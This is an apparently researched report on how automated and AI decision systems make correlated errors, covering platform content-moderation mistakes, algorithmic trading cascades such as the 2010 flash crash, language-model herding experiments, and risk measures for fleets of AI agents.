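Before the Covid-19 pandemic, YouTube's software flagged videos and sent them to human reviewers, who cleared millions of them each quarter. When the pandemic kept reviewers at home, the company could limit removals to what the remaining staff could check, or let the software remove more on its own. In *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020), YouTube said it had chosen to rely more on the software, knowing that this would remove some videos that broke no rule.

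The second quarter of 2020 was the first full quarter under the new arrangement. The figures below come from YouTube's transparency report, as reported in Neowin's *YouTube removed the most number of videos in a single quarter* (2020) for removals and Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter* for appeals.

| | January to March 2020 | April to June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | roughly half as many | 11.4 million |
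| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Videos reinstated | 41,000 | 161,000 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | 50% |

Removals and appeals both roughly doubled, so owners appealed about the same share of removals as before, just under 3%, even though an appeal was now twice as likely to succeed. One reason may be that YouTube stopped issuing strikes, penalties that can lead to losing a channel, for most videos it removed without human review. Without a strike, a mistaken removal did less harm, so owners had less reason to appeal.

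As with the insurance denials, successful appeals reveal only some of the errors. If 5% of the 11 million uncontested removals were wrong, about 550,000 more mistakes went uncorrected.

The episode has weaknesses as a natural experiment. The pandemic changed what people uploaded, and YouTube accepted lower accuracy on violent extremism and child safety, where removals more than tripled. The figures therefore can't separate the effect of losing human review from the effect of a lower threshold for removal. YouTube also assigned extra staff to appeals, and Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes* records a change that June in how it counted appeals.

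By September 2020 YouTube was planning to bring back more human review, according to Taiwan FactCheck Center's *AI執法過當 YouTube擬重增人工審查比重* (2020). Two years later it was still using software to find videos. Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines implementation update for Q2 2022* (2022) reported that YouTube removed 4.4 million videos that quarter, and that software had flagged 93% of them first.

### Meta's mistakes

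In January 2025 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, announced that it would rely less on automated scanning and concentrate on serious violations such as terrorism, child exploitation and fraud. Its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, wrote that scanning for every kind of violation had caused too many mistakes, according to EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* (2025). He estimated that one or two of every ten removals might have been wrong.

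Removals for hateful conduct fell from 7.4 million in the first quarter of 2024 to 3.4 million in the first quarter of 2025. Spam removals fell from 730 million to 366 million in one quarter, according to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* (2025). Spam removals were 436 million a year earlier, so part of that drop may be a return to normal after an unusually high quarter.

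Meta also reported that mistakes in the United States had fallen by about half. But a company that removes half as many posts will make about half as many mistakes even if its classifiers are no more accurate. The digital rights group SMEX (2025) objected that the new figures were unreliable because Meta had changed how it assessed and reported violations at the same time.

Later that year Meta began publishing its precision, the share of removals that were correct. It estimates this by having people label a sample. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) put precision at more than 90% on Facebook and 87% on Instagram. By mid-2026 it was about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026).

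Meta says it wrongly removes less than 0.1% of everything people post. Nightingale's *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'* reports that this share came to more than 36.5 million mistakes on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram in the third quarter of 2025. Together, that is about 570,000 a day.

Most of these errors may be unrelated, but at least some had a common cause. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) disclosed that a bug had more than doubled the number of false positives for "a very brief period" in late 2025, without giving its length. At the previous quarter's rate, one day of doubled errors would add about 570,000 wrong removals but raise the quarterly total by only about 1%. A reader of the quarterly figures would not have noticed the bug without Meta's disclosure.

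### Suspended accounts

Several platforms suspended large numbers of accounts by mistake in 2025. Pinterest blamed an "internal error" and denied that AI was responsible, according to All Global News' *Pinterest Admits Mass Bans Were a Mistake*. In June, Facebook suspended many groups, some with hundreds of thousands or millions of members. Meta told Social Media Today that a "technical error" caused the suspensions. Group administrators suspected AI, but Meta did not confirm this.

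The cause of a third wave is still unclear. Tens of thousands of people complained that Meta had wrongly banned their Facebook or Instagram accounts, often for supposed child sexual exploitation. More than 500 contacted the BBC, whose report *Angry, confused and worried about police* describes lost photographs, damaged businesses and fear of arrest. Meta denied that there was a wider problem, though it often restored accounts when the BBC asked about them. One former teacher appealed for a month, and the BBC understands that a human moderator then confirmed the ban. Meta later apologised and restored his account, then banned him again.

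The complaints don't show how many bans were wrong or whether the errors shared a cause, and independent review has not established either. Appeals Centre Europe hears disputes under the Digital Services Act. Its *Transparency Report* (2026) counts more than 14,000 requests to review suspensions by March 2026. More than 5,000 were within its remit, but it could judge fewer than 150 because platforms rarely supplied the relevant content. It overturned 35% of the suspensions it judged.

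In May 2026, Meta's AI systems for enforcing age limits and removing fake accounts suspended legitimate users, especially in Taiwan, according to OECD's *Meta's AI-Driven Account Purge Causes Mass Suspensions and Follower Losses* (2026), an AI-generated summary of press reports.

### Why platforms automate anyway

People alone could not review every post. TikTok removed 175 million videos worldwide in the last quarter of 2025, or about 0.5% of uploads, according to Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report*. That implies about 35 billion uploads. If a person spent 30 seconds on each, TikTok would need nearly 600,000 full-time reviewers.

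Software is also fast, which matters because a harmful video does most of its damage while people are watching it. TikTok removed 93% of the flagged content within a day of posting. YouTube made mistakes in the second quarter of 2020, but 44% of the videos it took down that quarter had no views, which was a real benefit.

Language models have strengthened the case for automated moderation. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a method for training models to moderate more accurately than the average person and almost as accurately as experts. In *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), Meta reported that in early tests its new systems caught more than twice as much adult sexual solicitation as human reviewers did and made over 60% fewer mistakes. Meta chose which results to publish, but it says it will switch only where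 the new systems consistently outperform the old ones, and that people will still make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts.

Another advantage is consistency. A model applies much the same reading of a rule to every post, while two tired reviewers may read it differently. Some newer models can apply a policy that the platform has written in ordinary language. Neumann and Turk (2026) warn in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* that a written policy cannot fully control what such a model does.

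Neumann and Turk mention relief for moderators' mental health among the promised benefits. Fewer people would have to look at cruelty all day, which is a strong reason to automate. But it is uncertain how much the remaining staff would benefit if software took the easy cases and left them the most disturbing ones.

Platforms are already employing fewer moderators. TikTok had 6,354 for the EU in October 2024 and 3,738 in its August 2026 disclosure, according to Social Media Today (2026). In the first half of 2026, it removed about 104 million posts in the EU, 94.1% of them without human review. Meta's EU moderation staff fell from about 7,700 to 5,900 within months (Social Media Today, 2026). Rechecking a removed post takes far less time than rechecking a customer's income documents, so a correction queue is less of a danger here than for the lender. But a smaller staff reviews fewer ordinary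 decisions, which gives it fewer chances to notice that something is wrong.

### What the European figures count

Platforms must submit their explanations for moderation decisions to the European Commission's public *DSA Transparency Database*. In a 2026 snapshot, it held 3.8 billion explanations from the previous 180 days, and platforms had marked 43% of the decisions, about 1.6 billion, as fully automated. Many of these have nothing to do with speech. Marketplaces dominate the total, and Google Shopping alone delists hundreds of millions of products a month, as Maynard notes in *EU · DSA Transparency Database · Monthly · 2023*.

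The labels are not always reliable either. The database has separate fields for automated detection and automated decisions. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025) reports that Facebook and Instagram had recorded no fully automated decisions in the database, although their own transparency reports described using them extensively.

By February 2026, users had appealed 165 million decisions through platforms' internal systems, and the platforms had reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* found that in the second half of 2025, the largest platforms reversed 17.7 million of 45.3 million appealed decisions, or 39%. YouTube reversed 9.6%, TikTok 46.2% and the fashion retailer SHEIN 93.5%.

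These figures, like the insurers' reversal rates, are not error rates, and platforms define complaints differently. TikTok's figures show how much the definitions matter. According to Social Media Today, TikTok reported that 97.6% of its automated decisions in that half-year were correct. On 100 million removals, that would mean 2.4 million errors, yet TikTok reversed about 7.1 million decisions after complaints. The complaints probably also cover other decisions, such as those about accounts or comments.

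Few users go further. Dispute bodies received about 15,000 cases in the same half-year and ruled against the platform in 85.5% of those they decided. Most of these rulings probably reflect missing evidence. At Appeals Centre Europe, 72% of decisions over an overlapping year were default rulings for the user because the platform had not supplied the content. When the centre could examine the content, it disagreed with the platform 59% of the time. It disagreed more often about posts that platforms had left up than about posts they had removed, so missed violations are also a large part of the problem.

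### More than the sum of wrong removals

A million wrong removals scattered across a platform mostly cause irritation, but if they all concern one subject or group of people, they can remove a point of view from public discussion, and the platform's average accuracy may barely change. Facebook removes hundreds of millions of posts a quarter for spam but fewer than 10 million for violence and incitement, according to Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025). If precision in a category with 10 million removals fell from 90% to 50%, there would be 4 million more mistakes, but precision across a total of 400 million removals would fall by only one percentage point. Meta measures each category separately for this reason. Errors concentrated on one group of speakers within a category could still go unnoticed without tests aimed at that group.

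Some evidence suggests that errors cluster. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) cites audits in which moderation systems were more likely to wrongly flag content about people's identities. The 2026 hate speech study found that accuracy varied by language, which partly explains why Arabic needed at least ten times as many human moderators as German for a similar reduction in exposure to hate. Errors could also cluster in a dialect if the classifier mistakes its everyday words for insults, but neither finding measures this directly.

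Timing can also increase the total harm. Meta lists major events among the causes of temporary spikes in wrong removals, so more mistakes may occur when people most want to speak. Appeals Centre Europe took an average of 65 days to decide a case. If a classifier wrongly removes posts about a candidate in the week before an election, restoring them two months later would be too late to inform voters. There is little evidence that this has happened, partly because the EU database records whether software made a decision but not whether the decision was right.

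People who have lost a post, or seen a friend lose an account, may also avoid the subject or replace ordinary words with code words. Removal counts do not include posts that people decided not to write, and the evidence for this effect is mostly anecdotal. Social Media Today reported that the June 2025 suspensions had frightened many Facebook group administrators, but it did not measure whether they or their members posted differently afterwards.

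## Trading: systems that act on the same signal at the same time

Trading systems affect one another through prices, whereas a lender that sets Ana's credit limit too low doesn't make Bruno's limit less accurate. Each sale pushes the price down a little, and the next trader's system uses that price in its own decision. A system can therefore have no fault in its model, sell as a sensible response to a falling price, and still lose money because thousands of other systems are selling too.

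Taken alone, a small trade is a low-stakes decision. Suppose an investor's AI agent buys 100 shares at $50 and changes its mind an hour later. If ten million of the company's shares change hands on a normal day, nobody will notice another 100. Traders often estimate the effect of an order with a square-root rule:

price change ≈ daily volatility × √(shares sold / shares traded in a day)

With a volatility of 2% a day, selling 100 shares lowers the price by about a third of a cent. If 100,000 agents have each bought 100 shares and all of them sell on the same day, the price falls by about 2%, or $1, which is about 300 times as much. Each agent can still undo its trade, but it can do so cheaply only if the others aren't selling too.

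### How selling leads to more selling

Suppose a fund buys $500 million of shares with $100 million of its own money and $400 million it has borrowed. Its bank lets it hold shares worth up to five times its own money. Bad news lowers the share price by 10%. The fund has lost $50 million, half of its own money, so it may now hold only $250 million of shares. It still has $450 million, so it must sell $200 million. These sales lower the price further, and other funds with the same shares breach their own limits and have to sell as well.

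Funds that don't borrow can also join the selling if they follow a volatility target, a rule that reduces holdings when prices swing more than usual. If measured volatility doubles, the fund may have to halve its holdings. Each fund has a good reason for its limit, but the limits lead them all to sell at once.

Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, gives a simple formula for the result. Let κ, the loop gain, be the further price fall that results from the sales a 1% fall sets off. Then:

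total fall = initial fall / (1 − κ)

If κ, the loop gain, is 0.4, an initial fall of 2% sets off sales that lower the price by another 0.8%, then 0.32%, and so on, for a total fall of about 3.3%. κ grows in proportion to the share of the market that follows such rules, so if twice as many investors adopt them, it rises to 0.8 and the total fall is 10%. If κ is 1 or more, the selling continues until something outside the loop stops it, such as new buyers or a trading halt.

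The formula assumes that twice as many sales move the price twice as far. Under the square-root rule, they move it only about 1.4 times as far, so the loop weakens as the selling grows. Kohli therefore expects most cascades to limit themselves, though they can still do a lot of damage first.

### August 2007

In the second week of August 2007, several hedge funds that used computers to choose shares had far larger losses than any in their records. Most of them were "market-neutral", meaning they balanced bets on rising shares with equal bets on falling ones, so a general rise or fall in the market should have had little effect on them. The American stock market rose on August 7 and 8, while the funds lost heavily.

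The funds did not publish their trades, so *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* (Khandani and Lo, 2007) simulates a simple strategy broadly similar to theirs. Each day the strategy buys the shares that did worst the day before and bets against those that did best. On Tuesday, August 7, it lost 1.16%, followed by losses of 2.83% on Wednesday and 2.86% on Thursday, and then it gained 5.92% on Friday. Its typical daily movement in 2006 had been about half a percent.

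Real funds borrowed heavily, and Khandani and Lo estimated that this would have multiplied the gains and losses by about four. A fund that began Tuesday with $100 would have had $75 left on Thursday evening. Friday's rebound would have brought it back to about $93 if it kept all its positions, but only to $84 if it halved them that evening. Cutting risk after such losses was prudent, and many funds' lenders may have required it, but a fund that did so locked in much of the loss.

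Khandani and Lo think the trouble began when one or more large funds sold quickly, perhaps to raise cash after losses on mortgages. Their sales moved prices against every fund with similar positions. Those funds then cut their own risk, which moved prices further. The rebound supports this account, since prices would probably have stayed lower if the funds had learned something bad about the companies.

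Funds had similar positions because they had searched the same historical data for patterns and bought standard risk models from the same few vendors. Competition had also reduced their profits. The simulated strategy earned an average of 1.38% a day before costs in 1995 and 0.13% in 2007. In 2007, it needed positions worth almost nine times its capital to earn as much as it had in 1998 with positions worth twice its capital. Crowding therefore made funds more alike and also encouraged them to borrow more, which brought them closer to their limits.

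Khandani and Lo called their first account tentative and later returned to the episode with transaction data (Khandani and Lo, 2011). Their simulations suggested a brief wave of selling on August 1 and a longer one on the morning of August 6, followed from August 8 by a withdrawal of the money normally available to buy when others sell. If that is right, most of the damage appeared only after the first sales were over.

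The funds' models were wrong about how easily the funds could sell their shares, though not necessarily about the companies themselves. Ease of selling depended on how many others held the same shares.

### The flash crash

By 2 p.m. on May 6, 2010, worries about Greek debt and other matters had lowered the Dow Jones index of large American companies by about 1.5%, according to the SEC, the American securities regulator. Kiplinger's *Lessons from the May 6 Flash Crash* reports that at 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund firm started a program to sell $4.1 billion of E-Mini futures, which track the S&P 500 share index.

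The program sold at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*. This rule is reasonable if heavy trading means there are plenty of buyers, but that afternoon it often meant that high-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, were passing the same contracts to one another. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about 49% of the total, but increased their holdings by only about 200, according to the regulators' report as quoted in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

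Under such a rule, the program's own sales can cause it to sell more. If each contract it sells leads to five trades in the next minute, the program sells another 0.45 of a contract in response, and the effect fades. With twelve trades, it sells another 1.08, and its sales speed up for as long as the contracts keep circulating.

The futures fell about 3% between 2:41 and 2:44. Arbitrageurs, who profit from price gaps between markets, bought the cheap futures and sold shares, so the fall spread to the stock market. WatersTechnology reported that about 8,000 different shares dropped by 5% to 15%. The Dow fell by nearly 1,000 points, then recovered to close 348 points down, according to MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010).

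How much blame the original order deserves is debatable. Its 75,000 contracts were only 1.3% of the E-Minis traded that day. Bart Chilton, a commissioner at the CFTC, which regulates futures, said there was no single culprit. *Crash Cart* (Chilton, 2010) says traders had been nervous all day and sellers were already struggling to find buyers when the program started. The two regulators' staff concluded that the interaction between automated programs can quickly drive buyers away and that high volume is not a reliable sign that buyers are there, which fits both views (reprinted in the blog post *SEC CFTC issues report on May 6 2010*, 2010).

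The funds in 2007 resembled one another, but the programs in 2010 belonged to different firms, had different aims and followed different rules. A regulator comparing their code would have found little in common. Their actions were still correlated because they all read and changed the same price and volume, so variety among systems is not enough to prevent this kind of correlation.

### Knight Capital

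On August 1, 2012, faulty software at the American trading firm Knight Capital repeated small orders for about 45 minutes. According to the SEC's 2013 order against the firm, Knight had installed new code on only seven of the eight servers that routed its orders. On the eighth, instructions meant for the new code activated an old function that kept sending orders without tracking whether they had already been filled. The system turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, and Knight lost more than $460 million.

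That is about 100 shares and $115 of loss per trade, so each trade would have counted as trivial under almost any scheme that grades decisions by their individual stakes. The errors were correlated because one faulty instruction produced every order. This required neither a loop nor the same fault at other firms. Knight's orders moved prices, which made its positions expensive to unwind, but the loss fell mainly on Knight.

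Knight also failed to detect and correct the error. Before the market opened, its systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but the firm had not set them up as alerts and nobody acted on them. Staff then tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated the old function on those servers too. Knight had only minutes to notice that the repair was bad, while someone correcting a credit-limit model has weeks.

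### Do language models follow the crowd?

People herd when they ignore what they know and copy others. If AI agents did this more than people, they would strengthen the loop. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) tested this by repeating a 2009 experiment by Cipriani and Guarino with language models in place of 32 financial professionals in London.

Eight traders take turns to buy, sell or do nothing. An asset is worth either 0 or 100, and each trader receives a private signal that is right 70% of the time. Traders also see the price and what others have done. In the first version, the price reflects earlier trades so fully that a trader should always follow her own signal. In the second, the price adjusts slowly, so copying the others is sometimes best.

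The professionals followed their signals in 46% of decisions in the first version and 51% in the second, while the models followed theirs in 61% and 97%. Cascades, in which a trader would make the same trade whatever her signal, made up 0 to 9% of the models' decisions and about 20% of the professionals'. When the models ignored their signals, they traded against the crowd.

Part of the reason is that the models paid too little attention to other traders. In one round, an agent received a bad signal after the price had fallen to 15.52. It reasoned that a bad signal leaves a 30% chance of a value of 100, which makes the asset worth 30, and decided to buy. But the low price already reflected the bad news behind earlier sales. Combining that price with another bad signal gives a value of about 7, so the agent should have sold. Nearly two thirds of the models' explanations used only the signal,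 as this one did.

Hansen and Lee then told the models when copying others was the profitable choice, as a rough stand-in for the tuning a financial firm would do. In the second version of the game, the models herded in 47% of decisions, and their average earnings rose from 3.8 to 15 units of the game's currency. They still passed up many chances to herd. A firm that trains its agents for profit may therefore bring back some of the herding that the untrained models avoided.

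In another variation, Hansen and Lee produced a shared error by using red for a good signal and green for a bad one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got every decision wrong, despite clear instructions, while the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet behaved much as before. All four models in the experiment are now old, and current ones may not have this weakness, but the result shows that changing the form of a signal can make a reliable model wrong every time.

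The experiment is good evidence that models don't simply copy trades. It can't show that their trades would be independent, because the experimenters gave each agent its own signal. If all eight agents instead used the same model to get their signal from the same news story, and the model misread it, each agent would follow its own signal and all eight would be wrong. Hansen and Lee deliberately set this problem aside.

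It is also unclear how agents behave in falling markets. Nagaraj and Lee show that if agents defer to one another more under stress, their errors become correlated even without a shared fault, but note that no experiment has tested whether agents do this. *Machine Spirits* (2026), a study of language models in simulated asset markets, is less reassuring than Hansen and Lee. It concludes that agents trying to maximise their earnings may make prices more volatile, and that bubbles are hard to predict.

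Shared models can also create hidden correlation inside one institution. *The Self Driving Portfolio* (2026) describes a system in which 21 agents each build a portfolio by a different method and another agent acts as chief investment officer. If they all run on one language model, their errors could turn the 21 methods into "a single hidden bet". The methods are ordinary mathematics and won't all give the same answer, so the risk is in the stage where the agents judge one another's work.

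### When AI agents manage household savings

Kohli's simulation, published in October 2026, models a market where AI agents manage the savings of many households. In a March 2026 survey that Kohli cites, 62% of 938 American investors said they used AI tools for investment decisions. As far as anyone knows, few of them let an agent trade on its own, so the simulation describes a possible future.

Each simulated agent reads the market, predicts which shares will do well, checks its client's risk and trades. Half the agents follow a volatility target, and three in ten halve their client's holdings after a 15% loss. Clients talk to their agents more after large price moves, which leads to more trades. The share prices come from the records of 20 large American companies between 1990 and 2022, and the agents' trades then move those prices according to a version of the square-root rule.

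Kohli took the concentration of models from chatbot usage figures, in which one provider had an 80.5% share, and the agreement between different models from earlier research. Agents also adapt somewhat to each client. With these numbers, the correlation between two agents' views averages about 0.49, so their effective number is about 2, however many millions of clients they serve. Even if every provider had only a tiny share, the effective number would rise only to about 3.5, because models from different companies agree so much.

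In Kohli's simulation, concentration made no clear difference to falls in the market as a whole, even when the market had only two effective investors. The agents' views are mostly about which shares are better than others, so an agent that sells one share usually buys another. If a million agents hold the same view, they move money from some companies to others, but the overall index barely changes. Under the risk rules, however, many agents sell shares of every kind on the same day and hold cash.

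In Kohli's simulations, the agents' own trades cause a five-day fall of at least 0.62% in the worst 1% of periods when they manage 1% of the market. This figure rises to 1.41% when they manage 5% and 2.16% when they manage 15%. Kohli also simulated a conventional automated adviser with the same views that reviews each client once a month, on staggered dates. The agents' falls were about 1.5 to 1.9 times as large as the adviser's. Since the advice is identical, the difference comes from continuous risk checks, immediate trading and clients' attention.

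The simulation also compares ways to reduce these falls, starting from a market in which agents manage 5%:

| Change | Effect on the size of the fall |
|---|---|
| Ten equal model providers instead of one dominant one | No measurable change |
| Risk rules with different settings for different clients | −52% |
| Trades spread over five days | −24% |
| A cap on agents' trading when it exceeds 20% of daily volume | −35% |
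| Varied settings, spread trades and the cap together | −63% |

The combined changes had no measurable cost to clients. Adding random noise to agents' views to make them independent multiplied the amount of trading and cost clients up to 2.3% a year.

Concentration does matter when a provider fails. Kohli made one provider's agents wrongly pessimistic for five days. The market fell by 1.05% if that provider was dominant and by 0.19% if it was one of ten equal providers. If every provider received the same false information, the market fell by over 1.2%, whatever the providers' market shares. This helps explain an apparent disagreement with Nagaraj and Lee, who recommend limiting dependence on any one model. They are concerned with a fault that strikes a whole fleet of agents. Kohli's results support them when the fault is in one provider's model, but changing the model has no effect on selling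 that starts with the risk rules.

Kohli also replayed past crises with agents managing 10% of the market, and the agents seem most dangerous in fast crashes. They would have deepened the 2020 crash, in which these shares fell by 39.7%, by 8.6 percentage points. In the slower decline of 2008, they would have made the low slightly shallower, because they sold early and had begun to buy again before the market reached it.

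These results depend on strong simplifications. The agents follow fixed rules and are not language models. The market contains 20 large companies and no bonds, and nobody in it makes money by predicting the agents' sales. In a real market, such trading could soften a fall or hasten it. Some estimates are also imprecise. With 5% of the market, for example, the agents' falls were 1.82 times as large as the conventional adviser's, give or take 0.79.

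The result on concentration depends especially on what the agents form views about. Kohli's agents start with a fixed share of savings in the stock market and mainly choose between companies. Real agents might read the same alarming headline and all advise their clients to leave the market, as in the test with false information, and concentration would then affect the whole index. So the finding is better evidence that shared risk rules are dangerous than that shared models are safe.

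### Circuit breakers and warnings

A circuit breaker halts trading after a large fall. During the flash crash, the futures exchange paused E-Mini trading for five seconds at 2:45:28 p.m., and prices soon began to recover. The pause interrupted the loop of programs responding to one another's trades, and it gave potential buyers a moment to decide.

For most of the trading day, American exchanges also halt all stock trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls by 7%. They did so on four days in March 2020. This protects against the largest crashes, but it comes late in a loop. Most of the falls in Kohli's simulation were far smaller than 7%, so they rarely triggered a halt. A halt also leaves the reasons for selling in place, so a fund that still exceeds its risk limit when trading resumes still has to sell. Traders who expect a halt may also hurry to sell before it. A cap on the agents' own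 trades can act sooner, but someone has to add up trades from many competing firms to know when to apply it.

Financial supervisors have already warned about correlated AI. Hansen and Lee cite a 2024 report by the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of national regulators, on the risk that firms will adopt similar models and make markets more correlated. Kohli lists reports by the International Monetary Fund in 2024 and the Bank of England in April 2025 that raise similar concerns about herding or concentration. Kohli objects that this work describes the danger without measuring it for AI wealth managers.

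Nobody appears to have traced an actual market crash to correlated AI models. The events of 2007, 2010 and 2012 all involved older kinds of software. They show that the loop and the repeated order do occur, but not that language models make either more likely. The lack of a known case is only mildly reassuring, because detailed data on trades by AI agents do not yet exist on any scale. Agents would also be hard to spot in ordinary statistics. In Kohli's simulation, the index's yearly volatility was 19.5% without agents and 19.7% when they managed 15% of the market. Even with full trading records, American regulators took almost five months to explain the flash crash, publishing their findings on September 30, 2010, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*.

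## Measuring the total exposure of a decision class

A decision class can cause little harm for years and then do most of its harm at once. Its average loss is therefore a poor measure of its aggregate exposure, which is the loss the whole class could cause, including in bad years. Banks and insurers have estimated bad-year losses for decades, and two of their measures apply directly to AI decisions.

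### Value at risk and expected shortfall

The 99% value at risk is the annual loss that a portfolio exceeds in only 1% of years. The 99% expected shortfall is the average loss in those years.

Suppose again that a system makes a million decisions a year, with an average error rate of 1% and a cost of $100 per error. This time, the system has a 1% chance each year of a fault that makes half of its decisions wrong. To keep the average at 1%, the error rate in all other years has to be about 0.505%. The owner then loses about $505,000 in an ordinary year and $50 million in a year with the fault. The expected loss is still $1 million a year, and half of it comes from the fault.

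The worst 1% of years are the years with the fault, so the expected shortfall is $50 million. If the errors were independent, it would be about $1.03 million.

Value at risk can miss such a fault altogether. The table keeps the ordinary error rate at 0.505% and varies the chance of the fault:

| Yearly chance of the fault | Expected loss | 99% value at risk | 99% expected shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
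| 0.1% | $0.55 million | $0.52 million | $5.5 million |
| 0.5% | $0.75 million | $0.52 million | $25.3 million |
| 0.9% | $0.95 million | $0.53 million | $45.1 million |
| 1.1% | $1.05 million | $49.9 million | $50.0 million |

If the fault has a 0.5% chance of occurring in a year, 99.5% of years are ordinary, so value at risk at the 99% level would be the same whether the fault cost $5 million or $50 million. It would even be lower than the expected loss. Once the chance passes 1%, value at risk jumps to about 95 times its earlier value, although the system has hardly changed, whereas expected shortfall rises steadily. A stricter level would still miss rarer faults. The international formula for banks' credit capital uses 99.9%, which would miss a fault with a one-in-2,000 chance.

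Value at risk can also understate a risk when an organisation splits it up. Suppose two classes of this size each have a 0.6% chance of a separate fault. Each has a value at risk of about half a million dollars, for a sum of about $1 million. But the chance that at least one fault occurs is about 1.2%, so the value at risk of both classes together is about $50 million. Expected shortfall doesn't have this problem, because the expected shortfall of a whole portfolio is never more than the sum of the figures for its parts.

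Nagaraj and Lee found a similar gap in a simulated AI agent that served customers and could make irreversible payments. Without controls, the 99% value at risk of a session was about $17,000 and the expected shortfall about $166,000. Human review and better ways to reverse actions brought value at risk below the chosen limit of $2,500. Expected shortfall stayed above that limit, because an irreversible payment of around $80,000 could still occasionally go through.

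### Probability, severity and reach

Nagaraj and Lee adapt the formula that banks use for loans, which multiplies the chance of default by the amount owed and the share of it that the bank would lose. For AI agents, it becomes:

expected harm = probability of a harmful action × severity × reach

If each action has a chance h of being harmful, the probability of at least one harmful action in T actions is 1 − (1 − h)^T, which grows with T. A lender's customer who faces a 0.1% chance of a harmful change at each monthly review has about a 1.2% chance of at least one over a year. Severity is the size of the harm multiplied by the share that nobody repairs. If the lender notices 80% of harmful changes and repairs 90% of those, 28% of the harm remains. Reach is the number of accounts, records or dollars that an action can affect.

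Multiplying the averages of the three factors gives too low a figure if the factors rise together. In the simulation, an attack on the agent made harmful actions more likely, harder to detect and wider in reach. The product of the averages was $838 per session, but the true average was $1,775, and one session in 1,000 lost more than $373,000. Attacks occurred in 3% of sessions and accounted for 98% of the worst 1%. A lender can have the same problem without an attacker. If a broken data feed supplies both the model and the staff who check it, errors become more common, less visible and more widespread on the same day.

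Srivastava and Sah's February 2026 framework also gives an expected loss, but their Knight Capital example treats the loss from one deployment as an average over many. They put Knight's loss at $440 million, the most it could have lost at $500 million, and the chance that a failure leads to harm at 0.9. From these figures they calculate a 0.98 chance of failure and infer that failure was nearly certain each time Knight deployed software. If one deployment in 100 failed, the average loss would be only $4.5 million, but a single failure could still ruin the firm. Their estimate that faster halts and human approval would have cut the expected loss to about $74 million depends on the same 0.98.

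### A floor that more agents do not lower

To get from the average to the bad years, Nagaraj and Lee consider a fleet of agents that run on one model. Each agent causes some harm of its own, independent of the others, with an average of μ. In addition, a shared shock occurs with probability p and adds an average harm of M per agent. As the fleet grows, the expected shortfall of the harm per agent approaches:

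M·p/(1 − τ) + μ

Here τ is the level of the expected shortfall, such as 0.99, so 1 − τ is the share of years that count as the worst. The formula holds when p is at most 1 − τ.

We can check the formula against the portfolio by treating each decision as an agent. The average loss per decision in ordinary years, μ, is $0.505. The fault raises it to $50, so M is $49.495. With p = 0.01 and τ = 0.99, the formula gives $50 per decision, or $50 million in total, as before. With p = 0.005 it gives $25.25 million, very close to the figure in the table. With p = 0.02 it would give almost $100 million, nearly twice the most the fault can cost, which is why the limit on p matters.

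The number of agents does not appear in the formula, because only their separate errors average out. In another of Nagaraj and Lee's simulations, a single agent needed a reserve of $2,245 to cover its recoverable losses in all but the worst 1% of cases. In a fleet of 256 agents, each needed $153 if the agents were independent and $782 if they shared a model.

The floor applies to harm per agent, so total harm keeps growing with the number of agents. When errors are independent, doubling the number of decisions multiplies the typical deviation of total harm from its average by only about 1.4, but doubling the number of decisions exposed to a shared fault doubles the harm that fault can cause.

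### Different models that still fail together

Running every agent on a different model would remove the shared shock but not necessarily the correlation. Nagaraj and Lee show this using a model in which agents respond to one another. Each agent's total harm is the harm it would produce on its own, which averages μ, plus λ times the average harm of the other agents, where λ measures deference and lies between 0 and 1. In a large fleet, the average harm is μ/(1 − λ).

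If λ is always 0.5, the average harm is 2μ. The fleet does more harm, but its owner can predict it just as well. But λ might instead be 0.2 in calm years and 0.8 in the 1% of years when the agents are under stress, perhaps because they have less time or weaker evidence. The average harm would then be 1.25μ in calm years and 5μ in stressful ones. The fleet's harm would quadruple all at once, even though the agents may have nothing in common except the conditions in which they talk to each other.

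Nagaraj and Lee suggest testing this conjecture about stress by repeating Hansen and Lee's herding experiment with tighter deadlines or conflicting signals. If they are right, dividing the agents into separate groups would help only when the groups came under stress at different times, which is unlikely in a market-wide panic. The result matters for agents that read each other's output, but it has little bearing on the imaginary lender's model, which decides on each account without using its other decisions.

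### Dividing the total among decision classes

An organisation with several decision classes also needs to know how much each one adds to the total. A standard method is to take the worst 1% of years for the whole organisation and calculate each class's average loss in those years. These averages add up exactly to the total expected shortfall.

Suppose a lender uses one model to set credit limits and another to block cards after suspicious payments. Both use the same data feed, which fails in one year out of 100. Staff decide on mortgages, and for simplicity we assume they make about the same number of mistakes every year.

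| Decision class | Expected yearly loss | Average loss in the worst 1% of years |
|---|---|---|
| Credit limits | $1 million | $50 million |
| Card blocks | $1 million | $20 million |
| Mortgages | $5 million | $5 million |
| Total | $7 million | $75 million |

Mortgages, where a single mistake costs most, account for 71% of the average loss but only 7% of the expected shortfall.

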